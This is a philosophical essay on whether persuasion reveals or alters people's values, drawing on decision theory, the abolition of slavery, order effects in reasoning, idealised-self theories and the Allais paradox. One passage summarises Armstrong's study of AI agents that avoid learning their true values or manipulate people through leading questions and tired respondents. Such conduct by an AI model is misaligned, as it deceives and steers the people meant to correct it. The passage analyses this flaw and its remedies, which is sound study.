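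Suppose that, before her friend arrives, Ruth expects the conversation either to raise her probability to 90% or to lower it to 2.5%. If she is reasoning well, these must average to her present 20%, so she has a one in five chance of being convinced (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2). If she is convinced, she pays the neighbour and expects a value of 6; otherwise she keeps her money and gets 0. The conversation is therefore worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to her, and she should welcome it.

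She should not welcome a conversation that would leave her at 20% but raise the weight she gives to exploitation from 10 to 45. It would lead her to pay the neighbour, which has an expected value of −1 by her present values. The two versions of her story look the same from the outside afterwards, but she would have agreed to only one of them in advance.

The theorem assumes that the information is free, that the agent responds to it correctly and that her utilities stay the same. Applying it to an argument also requires allowing for her logical uncertainty about what her own principles imply. Most real arguments are not free, because they take time and can embarrass people or require them to give things up.

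*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that are uncertain about their values and can influence what they learn about them. In one example, an agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to produce is cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer recommends. A badly designed agent would judge those later acts by its present values, scoring the cake at 0.5 and the deaths at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it would not ask. An agent that judged each act by the values it would have after the answer would score them at 1 and 3, for an average of 2, and would ask.

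Even the better design can fail. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly divided between cake and death until somebody tells it. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent will avoid asking. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask and might sacrifice something to get the answer. Armstrong calls this "motivated value selection" and lists subtler forms, such as asking people leading questions or waiting until they are tired.

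Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, its present probability that a value is correct must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" must therefore favour cake already. The condition must also hold given any fact. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and will find out which is harder to make before it acts. With no further news about its values, it expects to produce a value of 1.5, because it will make three of something it half values. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder option is right, it will make just one thing, worth 1, so it would rather not hear. Until the agent learns which option is harder, this news leaves cake and death equally likely to be right,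 so the agent can meet the condition on average and still avoid the news. An agent that met the full condition would not avoid free knowledge about its values, but Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build one.

People are at least as prone to this. The woman who buys Christmas presents might suspect that the case for giving the money to Oxfam is sound by her own standards, and put off seeing her persuasive friend until after the shops have closed. She may be reluctant only because she expects to be convinced and wants to enjoy one more Christmas first, but Good's reasoning would imply that she expects the friend to change her values.

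An agent's willingness to listen to an argument is an equally unreliable sign that the argument reveals values it already has. Armstrong also describes an agent that pursues one set of values until it receives a signal and then pursues another. At the switch, the agent gets credit for what it expected to achieve under the old values, minus what it expects to achieve under the new ones. It therefore has no reason to cause or prevent the signal. It would not mind hearing a message that replaced everything it cared about, even though such a message would not reveal its existing values.

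It is also hard to ask people such questions without telling them too much or too little about the argument. If someone tells Ruth that the argument would show that her principle covers the vase, she has already heard most of it. If he says only that it would make her pay the neighbour, she can't tell whether it would improve her estimate or lead her to give something more weight.

### Hostages, a novel and the abolition of slavery

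By most of these tests, Stockholm syndrome changes a hostage's values. She may approve of her new loyalty to her captors, but she would have refused to acquire it in this way, and she might have grown just as loyal to captors with the opposite cause. But suppose she has supported refugees all her life, and her captors tell her, truthfully, that soldiers burned down their village. Some of her sympathy may now come from a concern she already had. The sympathy she would have felt if she had read the same facts in a newspaper at home is better evidence of her earlier values than the loyalty she developed in captivity.

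Carlsmith offers a harder case, in which a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. The novel converts readers through what it says, without falsehoods or direct errors of logic. After reading it, you would see it as a window onto a more compelling vision of life, but for now it dismays you, even though you approve of reading novels. As an altruist, you also have good reason not to read it, since you would stop helping people. Carlsmith asks whether there is any true answer to the question of whether the book brainwashes or enlightens its readers.

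The question of whether the novel revealed or changed a particular reader's values might sometimes have an answer. Suppose she has always helped others only when someone was watching, and has privately resented it. Egoism explains her past conduct better than altruism does, and the novel may have shown her what she had cared about all along. If she has instead sent money anonymously to a former colleague for years, it is much more plausible that the novel changed her. Either reader might say that her kindness had been mere conformity, so her conduct before she read the novel is better evidence than her own account of it. Many readers will have a mixed record, and for them the question may have no answer.

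Slavery is the most important of the three examples, and people disagree about how its abolition affected values. Yudkowsky counts abolition as a change in terminal values. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), argues that moral progress in belief comes from a deeper grasp of concepts people already have. On her view, reformers got people to see what their existing idea of justice required and did not need to invent a new one.

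Much of the abolitionists' rhetoric fits her account. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood's pottery began making medallions of a kneeling man in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question relied on viewers already knowing what they owed to a man and a brother. John Newton, who wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, commanded slave ships in the early 1750s, after his conversion to Christianity, and had no scruples about the trade. In 1788 he publicly confessed that it had always been unjustifiable, and blamed inattention and self-interest for the failure to see this. His testimony is not conclusive, because he was endorsing his own change of mind, but when he commanded the ships he already belonged to a religion that required him to love his neighbour.

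As his mention of self-interest suggests, the last test can mislead. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, and many slaveholders plainly did not want to hear the arguments. Their reluctance does not show that the arguments would have changed their values, because people also avoid arguments that might show they are violating standards they already accept, especially when admitting it would threaten their wealth.

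Moody-Adams's account is less convincing about people whose principles supported slavery. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh attacked the idea that all men are created equal and defended slavery as a good form of society, so an appeal to equality could not have reminded him of something he already believed. To convert him, an abolitionist would have had to appeal to some other commitment of his or change what he cared about. Other defenders gave factual reasons, such as the supposed inability of enslaved people to govern themselves. By Sen's test, their support for slavery was non-basic if they would have dropped it on learning the truth. If they would have looked for another excuse instead, they probably didn't support slavery for the reasons they gave.

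Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, allows for more novelty than Moody-Adams does. He thinks people can learn new moral concepts and evaluations, as well as pick up the ones around them, and that this can produce dramatic change within one lifetime. "Learning" implies getting something right, so he needs a standard of success. For this he proposes features that many moral theories share, including impartiality, consistency and a concern with harm and benefit. By that standard, Fitzhugh would have learned something if he had become more impartial, whether or not he had cared about impartiality before.

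Society's turn against slavery doesn't show whether any individual discovered a value or changed one. A planter's grandson who grew up after abolition and hated slavery may never have changed his mind about it. Law and war also freed people, as much as argument did. The turn against slavery included some people who recognised what they already valued, some who came to value something else, and many who replaced their elders.

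### Values that leave a question open

We should credit a convert with a deeper, unchanged value only if that value explains something other than the change in dispute, as Ruth's principle explains her view of the surveyor. Otherwise we could say that every convert, Fitzhugh included, had some deeper value that stayed the same. In defending her claim that human values are malleable, Ammann (2023, *Premise one*) considers whether Garry, who has come to love poetry, has just found a better way of getting pleasure, which he valued all along. She answers that one can always postulate a higher value to explain any change below it. Saying that Garry seeks pleasure does not help us predict whether he will take to jazz.

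Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. Anna gives up meat because she has come to care about animals in a new way, which replaces one of her values. Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people with true ones. Ammann counts all three as genuine changes, provided the person could have taken a different path "in the relevant sense". If the path was inevitable, one could say that a latent value had merely unfolded. She gives the example of a child whose hatred of violence is consistent with growing up to be a pacifist, but also with coming to think the state should have a monopoly on force because this keeps violence down.

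Whether an argument revealed a value or changed it depends on whether the person could have reached a different answer without making a mistake by the standards she already had. Ruth could have reached a different answer by misunderstanding her friend, but that would not show that her principle left the case of the vase open. An inevitable change does not necessarily reveal an existing value, either. If a brain disease reliably made its victims indifferent to their families, it would not be revealing a latent indifference.

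Ammann also argues that people must sometimes change their values because they meet situations they have never considered. This does happen, but a new situation does not always require a new value. The first people to drive cars did not need a new value to know that they shouldn't drive into children. Artificial wombs, one of Ammann's examples, might be different, because our existing ideas about parenthood may not be enough to determine who a child's parents would be.

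The philosopher Henry Richardson offers a more exact account of how people fill such gaps. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) and earlier work, he describes making a norm or an aim more specific by adding details about who should do what, when, how and for whom. The new version has to narrow the old one, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old. People choose between possible versions by how well they fit their other commitments. For the brothers who wanted to divide their mother's house fairly, "equal halves" and "a larger share for the one who nursed her" could both be specifications of "fairly". But the brother's idea of fairness may already have excluded one of them, in which case the cousin did not complete it. Richardson's account sharpens the question, but answering it still requires evidence of what the brother meant by "fairly" before the cousin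 spoke.

Putnam's example of Theresa is one reason to think that people's values leave questions open. Theresa is torn between a sensual life and an ascetic religious one. If she chose the sensual life, she would prefer one lover, A, to another, B. Yet she ranks neither life with A nor life with B above or below the religious life. If she were indifferent between life with B and the religious life, even a small improvement would decide the choice, and she would prefer life with A to the religious life, but she doesn't. Standard decision theory requires a complete ranking of options and so counts Theresa as irrational, but she may just not have made up her mind.

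An economist challenged Putnam with a dilemma. If something in Theresa already determines what she will choose, then she already has a preference and doesn't know it, which is in effect the claim that arguments only reveal values. If not, some accident in her surroundings will decide, and she might as well toss a coin. Putnam replies that something inside a person can cause her choice without being a preference. A weak stomach might keep Theresa away from the wine and rich food of her sensual life, but it would be odd to call it a preference for prayer. Nor would a coin toss do, because Theresa wants to decide for reasons that she can give. In a later version of the story, she is a doctor choosing between becoming a wealthy specialist and practising in a very poor community in India. There are good reasons on both sides, and the ones she acts on will be part of who she becomes. Her earlier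 values can supply those reasons without having settled which she should act on.

Other people move towards a value that they can barely make out, which Agnes Callard calls aspiration in her 2018 book of that name. Someone may try to learn to enjoy haute cuisine because she suspects that there is something good in it. She has, in a phrase Ammann quotes, an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". She wants every lesson, and she approves of the process before, during and after it. She would pass nearly all the tests, even though at the start she only wanted to love such food and did not yet love it. Approval of a process is evidence that the change was welcome, not that the value existed beforehand.

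For people like Theresa and the brother, "revealed or changed?" is a false choice, at least on the questions that their values had left open. The choice is real for Ruth, whose principle covered the vase, and for the man who stopped caring about promises. A value can also be complete even if it is hard to say what it implies, just as a digit of pi is fixed even if nobody has computed it.

Accepting one moral argument may settle questions that were open before. Once the brother has agreed that nursing his mother earned a larger share of the house, someone can point out that a neighbour who cooked for her every day deserves something too. If he accepts this, the second argument reveals what follows from a value that the first one gave him. If another cousin had persuaded him first that love should never expect payment, he might have refused the neighbour on principle and been just as consistent.

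## Whether the order of the arguments affects where an agent ends up

The brother's view of what he owed the neighbour depended on which cousin spoke to him first. Wei Dai suggested in *Morality Isn't Logical* that moral reasoning in general might work this way, so that someone who considered the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, might accept "an entirely different set of conclusions". He feared that such reasoning might be only a random walk. He thought Yudkowsky had at least once assumed that the conclusions would not depend on order or mood.

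A person whose moral views follow a random walk never settles, but if she changes her mind about fairness every few months, she has some reason to distrust her current opinion. The order of the arguments can also affect someone who settles permanently, because the first argument she accepts leads her to reject the others. She will feel that she has found her real convictions, even though hearing the arguments in a different order might have led her to different ones.

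### How the first argument can win

Suppose the brother accepts any plausibly argued conclusion that is consistent with his existing views. One cousin argues for p, that nursing their mother earned a larger share of the house. The other argues for q, that love should never expect payment and the shares should be equal. Both p and q are consistent with his existing views, but not with each other. If he hears the case for p first, he accepts p and then rejects q. If he hears the case for q first, he accepts q and then rejects p. In both cases he hears both arguments, makes no logical mistake and ends up with consistent views. If he faced ten separate questions like this, he could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers, depending on the order in which he heard the arguments on each.

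Few people follow such a rigid rule, but a milder one can have the same effect. Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* mentions a model in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she makes all her views fit together. Say the first cousin gives the brother an attachment of 2 to p, and it grows to 4 after he spends a week arranging his other opinions around it. An argument for q with a strength of 3 would have outweighed that attachment on the first day but no longer does.

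If the brother's weights are fixed, he can keep order from mattering by hearing both cousins before he decides. If he gives q a weight of 3 and p a weight of 2, he will choose q whoever speaks first. But arguments can also change the weights. His wife might point out that equal shares would suit him, since he did none of the nursing, and that people overrate arguments they profit from. Suppose he then cuts the weight of q to 1, so p wins. A friend might reply that people overcorrect after being called selfish, and that he should restore his original weights. If he sides with whichever of these two he hears first, order matters again, this time by affecting how he weighs arguments. If he weighs their advice instead, he needs another rule for doing that. He also can't wait until he has heard every argument, because there could always be another and the house has to be sold.

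If an agent decides by weighing arguments, order and mood may matter mainly when the question is close. If a bad night's sleep can shift each weight by 1, it can reverse a decision between 3 and 2 but not one between 9 and 2. It is hard to imagine any order of arguments that would have convinced the mother it was fair for her eldest to choose every film. Only experiments can show how often people's moral questions are close enough for order to matter.

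### True statements in a misleading order

Order can matter even when every step is a proof, not just in looser moral arguments. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a 2016 result by the AI researcher Abram Demski, shows this for a Bayesian reasoner, one who responds to new information by ruling out the possibilities it excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Someone who chooses which true theorems to prove to this reasoner can push its belief in an undecided sentence up or down as far as they like.

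Suppose a man in 1850 thinks it 50% likely that everyone's interests count equally (x) and 40% likely that women should have the vote (y). He sees no connection between the two until a speaker convinces him that x implies y.

| Possibility | At first | After learning that x implies y | After also learning y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| x but not y | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| y but not x | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
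| neither | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| **Total for x** | **0.50** | **0.29** | **0.50** |

The speaker's argument rules out the second row. The other three add up to 0.7, so the probability of x is now 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. The man doubts the principle more than before because it implies something he doubts. If somebody later convinces him on separate grounds that women should vote, his confidence in x returns to one half. The speaker misled him without saying anything false, by telling him that x implies y but not that y is true anyway.

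In general, learning that x implies y multiplies the odds of x by the prior probability of y given x. Here the odds fell from 1:1 to 0.4:1. If the probability of y given x is one half or less, the odds at least halve, and ten halvings take even odds to 1:1,024. To raise the belief instead, the speaker proves that *not*-x implies truths that the reasoner finds doubtful.

In mathematics, the speaker never runs out of such truths. Suppose that, given x, the reasoner assigned every provable sentence a probability above one half and every refutable sentence a probability below one half. A computer can calculate these probabilities, so it could use them to tell provable sentences from refutable ones, but logicians have proved that no program can always do this. So the reasoner must assign one half or less to some provable sentence, or one half or more to some refutable one. In the second case,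 the sentence's negation is provable and has a probability of one half or less. Either way, the speaker has a y to use. The reasoner's new probabilities are still computable, so the speaker can repeat the process.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* credits this version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant and extends the result to a reasoner who updates on the fact that a sentence is provable rather than on the sentence itself. It also gives a real example, the Banach–Tarski theorem, which states that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem's proof relies on the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets, and learning of this consequence may make people less confident in the axiom.

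Order affects the mathematician differently from the brother. The brother could hear the same two arguments and end up with either view, depending on which came first. Two Bayesian reasoners who start with the same probabilities and learn the same finite list of truths always end up with the same beliefs, because they have ruled out the same possibilities. But there are infinitely many theorems, so the order determines which ones the mathematician has heard at any given moment. The speaker can lower the mathematician's confidence in x to one in a thousand, raise it to 999 in a thousand, and keep alternating forever. People discussing ethics are in a similar position, since they have heard only some of the relevant arguments.

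A commenter suggested that the swings would stay within limits if the speaker followed every proof that x implies y with a proof that not-x implies y. Together the two proofs establish y, so this amounts to telling the man in 1850 the rest of the story at once.

Demski worried less about hostile speakers than about reasoners who mislead themselves by what they choose to think about next. A vegetarian might work out the strange implications of meat-eaters' principles and never examine her own. She could grow more certain without making a mistake at any step. One suggestion was that reasoners should take account of how their evidence was selected. If you know that someone is showing you only the blue balls from a ball pit, you should conclude little about the other balls. People discount what a lawyer tells them for this reason, but selection is harder to notice when you are doing it yourself.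 Demski had not found a good way to build such caution into the reasoner.

### A reasoner that resists

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) described a solution by Sam Eisenstat. He gives every sentence a fixed positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. The reasoner imagines a random process that draws sentences one at a time according to their weights and discards any that contradict, by propositional logic, the sentences it has already kept. The probability of x is the chance that the process eventually draws and keeps x. When somebody proves a sentence, the reasoner treats it as the latest one kept.

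If x has a weight of 0.02 and nobody has refuted it, there is at least a 2% chance that nature will announce it next, however many discouraging implications the reasoner has heard. The probability of x is therefore at least 2%. If not-x has the same weight, the probability of x also cannot rise above 98% unless somebody proves it.

The reasoner's beliefs also settle down, and where they settle depends only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order. This happens because nature will probably announce only a limited number of sentences before it announces x or not-x. Once the reasoner has learned all it ever will about how those sentences are connected, later proofs mostly concern sentences that nature would probably announce after x or not-x, so they have almost no effect on the probability of x.

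The protection is weak for most sentences. At most 50 can have a weight of 2% or more, and infinitely many must have weights close to zero, so their probabilities could still swing almost the whole way from 0 to 1 before settling. The reasoner also never learns that a speaker is selecting the proofs, so even after a hundred one-sided theorems it expects later ones to be drawn at random. A speaker can also leave theorems out, and someone who never hears half of them may end up with different beliefs from someone who hears them all.

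Where the beliefs settle also depends on the initial weights, but this is consistent with the claim that arguments reveal values. If two people start with different values, good arguments should lead them to different conclusions. The claim requires only that a person's final conclusions depend on her initial values and not on the order in which she hears the arguments. Eisenstat's reasoner shows that a mind far short of logical omniscience could meet this requirement.

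A misled mathematician can also hope for a proof or a refutation, and once he has one, it no longer matters how he got there. The mother's question about Friday films was settled in much the same way. Wei Dai and his critics disagree about whether anything could settle how much people owe to strangers. In the meantime, the woman with the savings has to do something with her money, whereas the mathematician can usually leave a sentence undecided.

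There can be a fact about something even when opinions about it are changeable. The undecided sentence may be true the whole time that somebody is raising and lowering the mathematician's confidence in it. Similarly, a clever neighbour might have lowered Ruth's probability that her principle covered the vase to 5%, even though it did cover it. For agents like Ruth, order-dependence is a reason to distrust their opinions about their values, but not to deny that they have values.

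The problem is worse for idealising subjectivists, because they treat the improved self's values as the standard. If the order of the improvements could affect which values a person ends up with, these subjectivists cannot call one result correct on the grounds that it matches what was valuable all along, so they have to explain which result counts and why.

### Which improved self to consult

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that full information would solve this problem. Two versions of you might eventually read every book and have every experience, but in different orders, and still end up with very different values, as people do in ordinary life. For example, you might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If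 you had met someone else first, you might have read all the same books and still become a different person.

Full information is attractive because a person who had it would have nothing more to learn from the world. But many idealising subjectivists agree with David Hume that facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If so, Carlsmith argues, knowing all the facts is not enough, and a fully informed person with conflicting values still needs a way to resolve the conflict. Appealing to what she would decide when calm requires explaining why that is better than what she would decide when angry, and favouring simple principles requires deciding how many intuitions to sacrifice for simplicity. Carlsmith considers borrowing whatever balance works in subjects with right answers, such as physics. Physicists have reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about the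 physical world is often simple, but that reason does not carry over to ethics if there is no independent truth about value.

A person choosing her own procedure faces the same problem as Giovanni, who may be as torn about procedures as he is about suits. Letting her improved self choose would require first knowing which procedure produces that self. Many procedures would produce a self who approves of the procedure used, just as someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

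Adding more checks does not help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. It feels to him like a game of naming the largest number. An arbitrary stopping point would be a problem for idealising subjectivists, because they need a procedure whose result *is* the truth about what is valuable for a person. Someone making a practical decision can stop when the answer seems good enough.

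Even a procedure with a definite result might produce someone whose judgement the original person could not assess. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny machines computing something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but he still could not tell from this whether the process would help him see what he values or turn him into an alien. Similarly, if an ant were turned into a godlike mind, few people would think that the mind's opinions determined what the ant really valued.

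One could require an improved self to justify its advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, examines Railton's theory, in which the fully informed self acts as an adviser. Suppose a man's informed self has a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The informed self wants the ordinary self to convert too, though the ordinary self has no good reason to. Shemmer proposes that such advice should count only if someone the ordinary self reasonably trusts could see the justification for it. This would exclude the advice to convert, because the information does not favour converting over staying as he is. It would also put galaxy Joe's advice in doubt until someone closer to Joe could explain what the machines are for.

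A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next. This would create a chain of advisers, each able to understand the one after. The commenter thought this worked well for removing obvious defects but would soon lead back to hard questions about which improvements are best. Even an early step can alter the balance between a person's conflicting desires. A person could therefore approve every step and still end up with different values, just as the chess club's members approved every step in turning it into a wine society.

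### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raise the earlier problem of whether anyone could be fully informed in the sense these theories need. Rosati opens with choices like Theresa's, who is torn between a sensual life and a religious one. Whichever she chooses, she will come to value some of what that life contains. To compare the two fairly, she would have to know what each is like for the woman living it. But as Shemmer summarises the objection, experiencing something from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one, so nobody could occupy all the points of view needed for the comparison.

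Theresa could compare the two lives by living them in turn. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, outlines two versions of this. If she remembers the first life during the second, she will not experience the second as someone who had lived only that life would. After thirty years of lovers, a nun may find the convent restful or unbearable for reasons unknown to a woman who entered it at eighteen. The order of the lives could therefore decide which she prefers. If she forgets each life before starting the next, order no longer has this effect, but she judges each life without knowing the other. She may prefer the convent while living as a nun and her lovers while living with them, which leaves the choice between the two lives unresolved.

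Sobel also argued, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A man may treasure an evening with his old friends because he does not know how many more they will have. A version of him who has lived through every possible evening may not find this one special, but it would be odd to conclude that he was wrong to treasure it.

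Rosati adds that a woman who hears what her fully informed self wants for her may not care, because she may think that this person is "not really her". Rosati sensibly allows that the informed self may still have authority if it speaks to the concerns that made the woman want a better-informed view. If she wanted to know whether a career in medicine would make her happy, a version of herself who has tried it can help her, but not if that version has lost interest in happiness and wants her to join a silent religious order, because that advice doesn't answer her question.

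How serious these objections are depends on how precise the comparison has to be. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. A thesis by Stephen Campbell, which the discussion summarises, argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and compares this to ranking flavours of ice cream. Another participant suggested that if informed selves disagree about two lives, it may be that neither life is better and they are not equally good either. That fits Theresa well, but it also means that no amount of information would reveal which life she had preferred all along.

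### Whether the values are there to be found

Gloor distinguishes two possibilities about idealised values that people often conflate. The values may be "here for me to discover", so that open-minded reflection has a single outcome and repeating it would not lead to vastly different conclusions. Or they may be under-defined, so that even someone who knew everything about a person could find no uniquely correct way to identify what that person values. Gloor treats how well defined values are as a matter of degree.

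Gloor imagines a person in a comfortable house by a lake, with as long as he needs to think and an AI adviser that can run simulated copies of him. He could use the copies to find out what he would have concluded if he had read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after discovering LessWrong instead of before. If the copies agreed, he would have good evidence that the order of his reading did not matter, but if they disagreed, he would have to decide for himself which one to believe.

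Even the house could affect the result. Years alone might make him lonely, while the company of friends would give him a reason to sympathise with their values. Gloor also notes that people sometimes devote themselves to a cause out of desperation at how much needs doing. In the house, with the outside world paused, there would be nobody to rescue, and working out one's values might feel more like finally writing a novel than like a mission. Some people would think that a person who no longer feels any urgency about suffering has lost sight of something, rather than been freed from a distortion. Calm is also a mood, so Wei Dai's worry about mood applies to calm reflection too.

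He would also have to decide when to stop, because someone who keeps an open mind forever never reaches a conclusion. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, the time to form convictions is when he can see what they are. If there are not, Gloor thinks no time is obviously correct. Designing a long programme of simulated experiments takes judgement, and a person may be better at judging familiar moral questions than at judging such a design. So it can be reasonable to form some convictions early, though Gloor advises nearly everyone against settling everything at the start or leaving everything open.

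Gloor does not think his own views have moved at random. He tried to follow logical arguments and appeals to stable intuitions about how moral judgements should apply to everyone, and he feels that he has made progress. That feeling is some evidence against a random walk. It is weaker evidence against the other kind of order-dependence, in which the first good argument determines how someone judges all the later ones, because such a person would also remember making steady progress. Gloor concludes that people partly discover their values and partly have to create them.

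### What every reasonable order has in common

Defenders of the claim that arguments reveal values can respond by counting only the conclusions a person would reach in every reasonable order. The brother thinks he should get less than half the house if he hears about nursing first, and exactly half if he hears about love first. Neither order leads him to think he should get more than half. If he had hoped for a larger share because he has more children, either cousin could show him that this was not what he meant by dividing the house fairly.

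In Trevor Bench-Capon's formal model, people's conclusions depend on how they rank their values, not on the order in which they hear arguments. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* describes a model in which each argument promotes or protects a value, and an objection defeats it only if the objection's value ranks at least as high. The main result is that people may have to accept some arguments however they rank the values.

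*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) applies the model to a driver's choice about whether to change lanes, in a case that involves a drunk driver and the death of a passenger. It considers seven arguments and two values, respecting moral rules and producing good consequences. Two arguments succeed whichever value ranks first, including the argument that the passenger's death would not be murder. Two fail under either ranking, including the argument that it is moral to kill the drunk driver to stop him from causing further harm. The other three depend on the ranking. So two people who rank the values differently can still agree about four of the seven arguments.

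Similarly, Carlsmith expects that few of his possible improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium, however much they disagreed about other things. He could then say that eating bricks would be a mistake by his own standards, even if no single improved self is the right one. People who disagree about the best voting procedure can likewise all reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

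This reply protects only the conclusions that survive every order, and there may be fewer of these as more arguments come in. Suppose a third cousin argues that need should count, and that the brother with more children needs the money more. Some orders would then leave the brother thinking that he should get more than half after all. Bench-Capon offers methods for changing the status of an argument by adding others to the debate. The reply also needs a standard for which orders are reasonable. Hypnosis and flattery are easy to rule out, but if defenders exclude every order that leads to a conclusion they dislike, agreement among the rest will show little.

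Even if an agent arrives at the same value whatever the order of the arguments, this does not quite prove that the agent already held it. Carlsmith imagines an idea so seductive that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it. Those versions would all agree, but he might still think that something had gone wrong. This is unlikely, and agreement usually makes it more likely that a person's earlier values had already determined her conclusion. To be confident, one would also want signs of the value in how she behaved before she heard any of the arguments.

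The other reply is to accept that several different results may be permissible. A person's values may be vague in the way baldness is. Some men are plainly bald, though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. This reply can be awkward for someone who wants to defer to an ideal version of herself. *Whose expected value?* considers the principle that you should expect one act to do more good than another exactly when you expect an ideal reasoner with your evidence to rate it higher. It cites Carlsmith's doubt that there is a uniquely correct way to construct such a reasoner. It warns that if there isn't, our expectations may become so indeterminate that we have no idea which of our acts would do more good. A charity director whose possible ideal selves are split between malaria nets and animal welfare could not use the principle to choose between them.

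She could choose one of the permissible options herself. Carlsmith favours something like this, and thinks a person may do it even when all her improved selves agree. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self and whatever in him had produced it. On this view, what a person would value after more reflection is a further fact about her, and she still has to decide how to respond to it. Once the brother has heard all his cousins, he can likewise choose a division he can defend and stand by it, though he would be wrong to say he had always thought it was the fair one.

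## Experiments in which people correct their choices to fit a principle they accept

Nobody asked the brother what he thought about fairness before his cousins began to argue, so there is no record to compare with what he thinks now. Economists can get such a record by studying choices between lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability for each. They can state a principle about these choices exactly, which they call an axiom, ask a person whether she wants to follow it, and check whether she does. If her choices break an axiom she has accepted, they can show her the conflict and see whether she gives up the choices or the axiom.

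### Allais's gambles and Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris. Savage printed them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), with these probabilities:

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

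The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4. According to Slovaronline's *Allais paradox*, many people choose 1 and 4, as Savage did. Both choices look sensible, since Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune while Gamble 2 carries a small risk of getting nothing, and Gamble 4 offers a prize five times as large as Gamble 3's with almost the same chance of winning.

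Together, though, the two preferences conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their prizes, weighted by probability. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero, and let *u* and *v* be the utilities of $500,000 and $2,500,000. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that *u* > 0.1*v* + 0.89*u*, or 0.11*u* > 0.1*v*. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.1*v* > 0.11*u*, which contradicts the first inequality.

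The choices break the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Suppose A is $500,000 for certain, and B is a ten in eleven chance of $2,500,000. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of playing A, Gamble 2 gives an 11% chance of playing B, and both pay $500,000 otherwise. Gambles 3 and 4 give the same 11% chances of playing A and B, but pay nothing otherwise. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore choose 1 and 3, and someone who prefers B should choose 2 and 4.

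Savage came to see his choices this way by imagining a hundred numbered tickets. Eighty-nine of them pay the same whichever gamble he picks from a pair, so he could ignore them. The other eleven give him the same choice in both pairs, between $500,000 outright and a ten in eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original choices.

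Savage's position was like Giovanni's. He preferred 1 to 2, preferred 4 to 3, and accepted independence. Any two of these were compatible, but not all three. The axiom required only that his two choices match, so he could also have kept Gamble 4 and switched from 1 to 2. He decided which choice to change by answering a simpler question, about A and B. If he had preferred A to B all along, the argument showed him what that preference implied for Gambles 3 and 4. Allais gave up the axiom instead, because he thought it reasonable to value certainty for its own sake. Savage also had a theory to defend, so his change of mind is weak evidence about what other people would do.

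### Early attempts to find out

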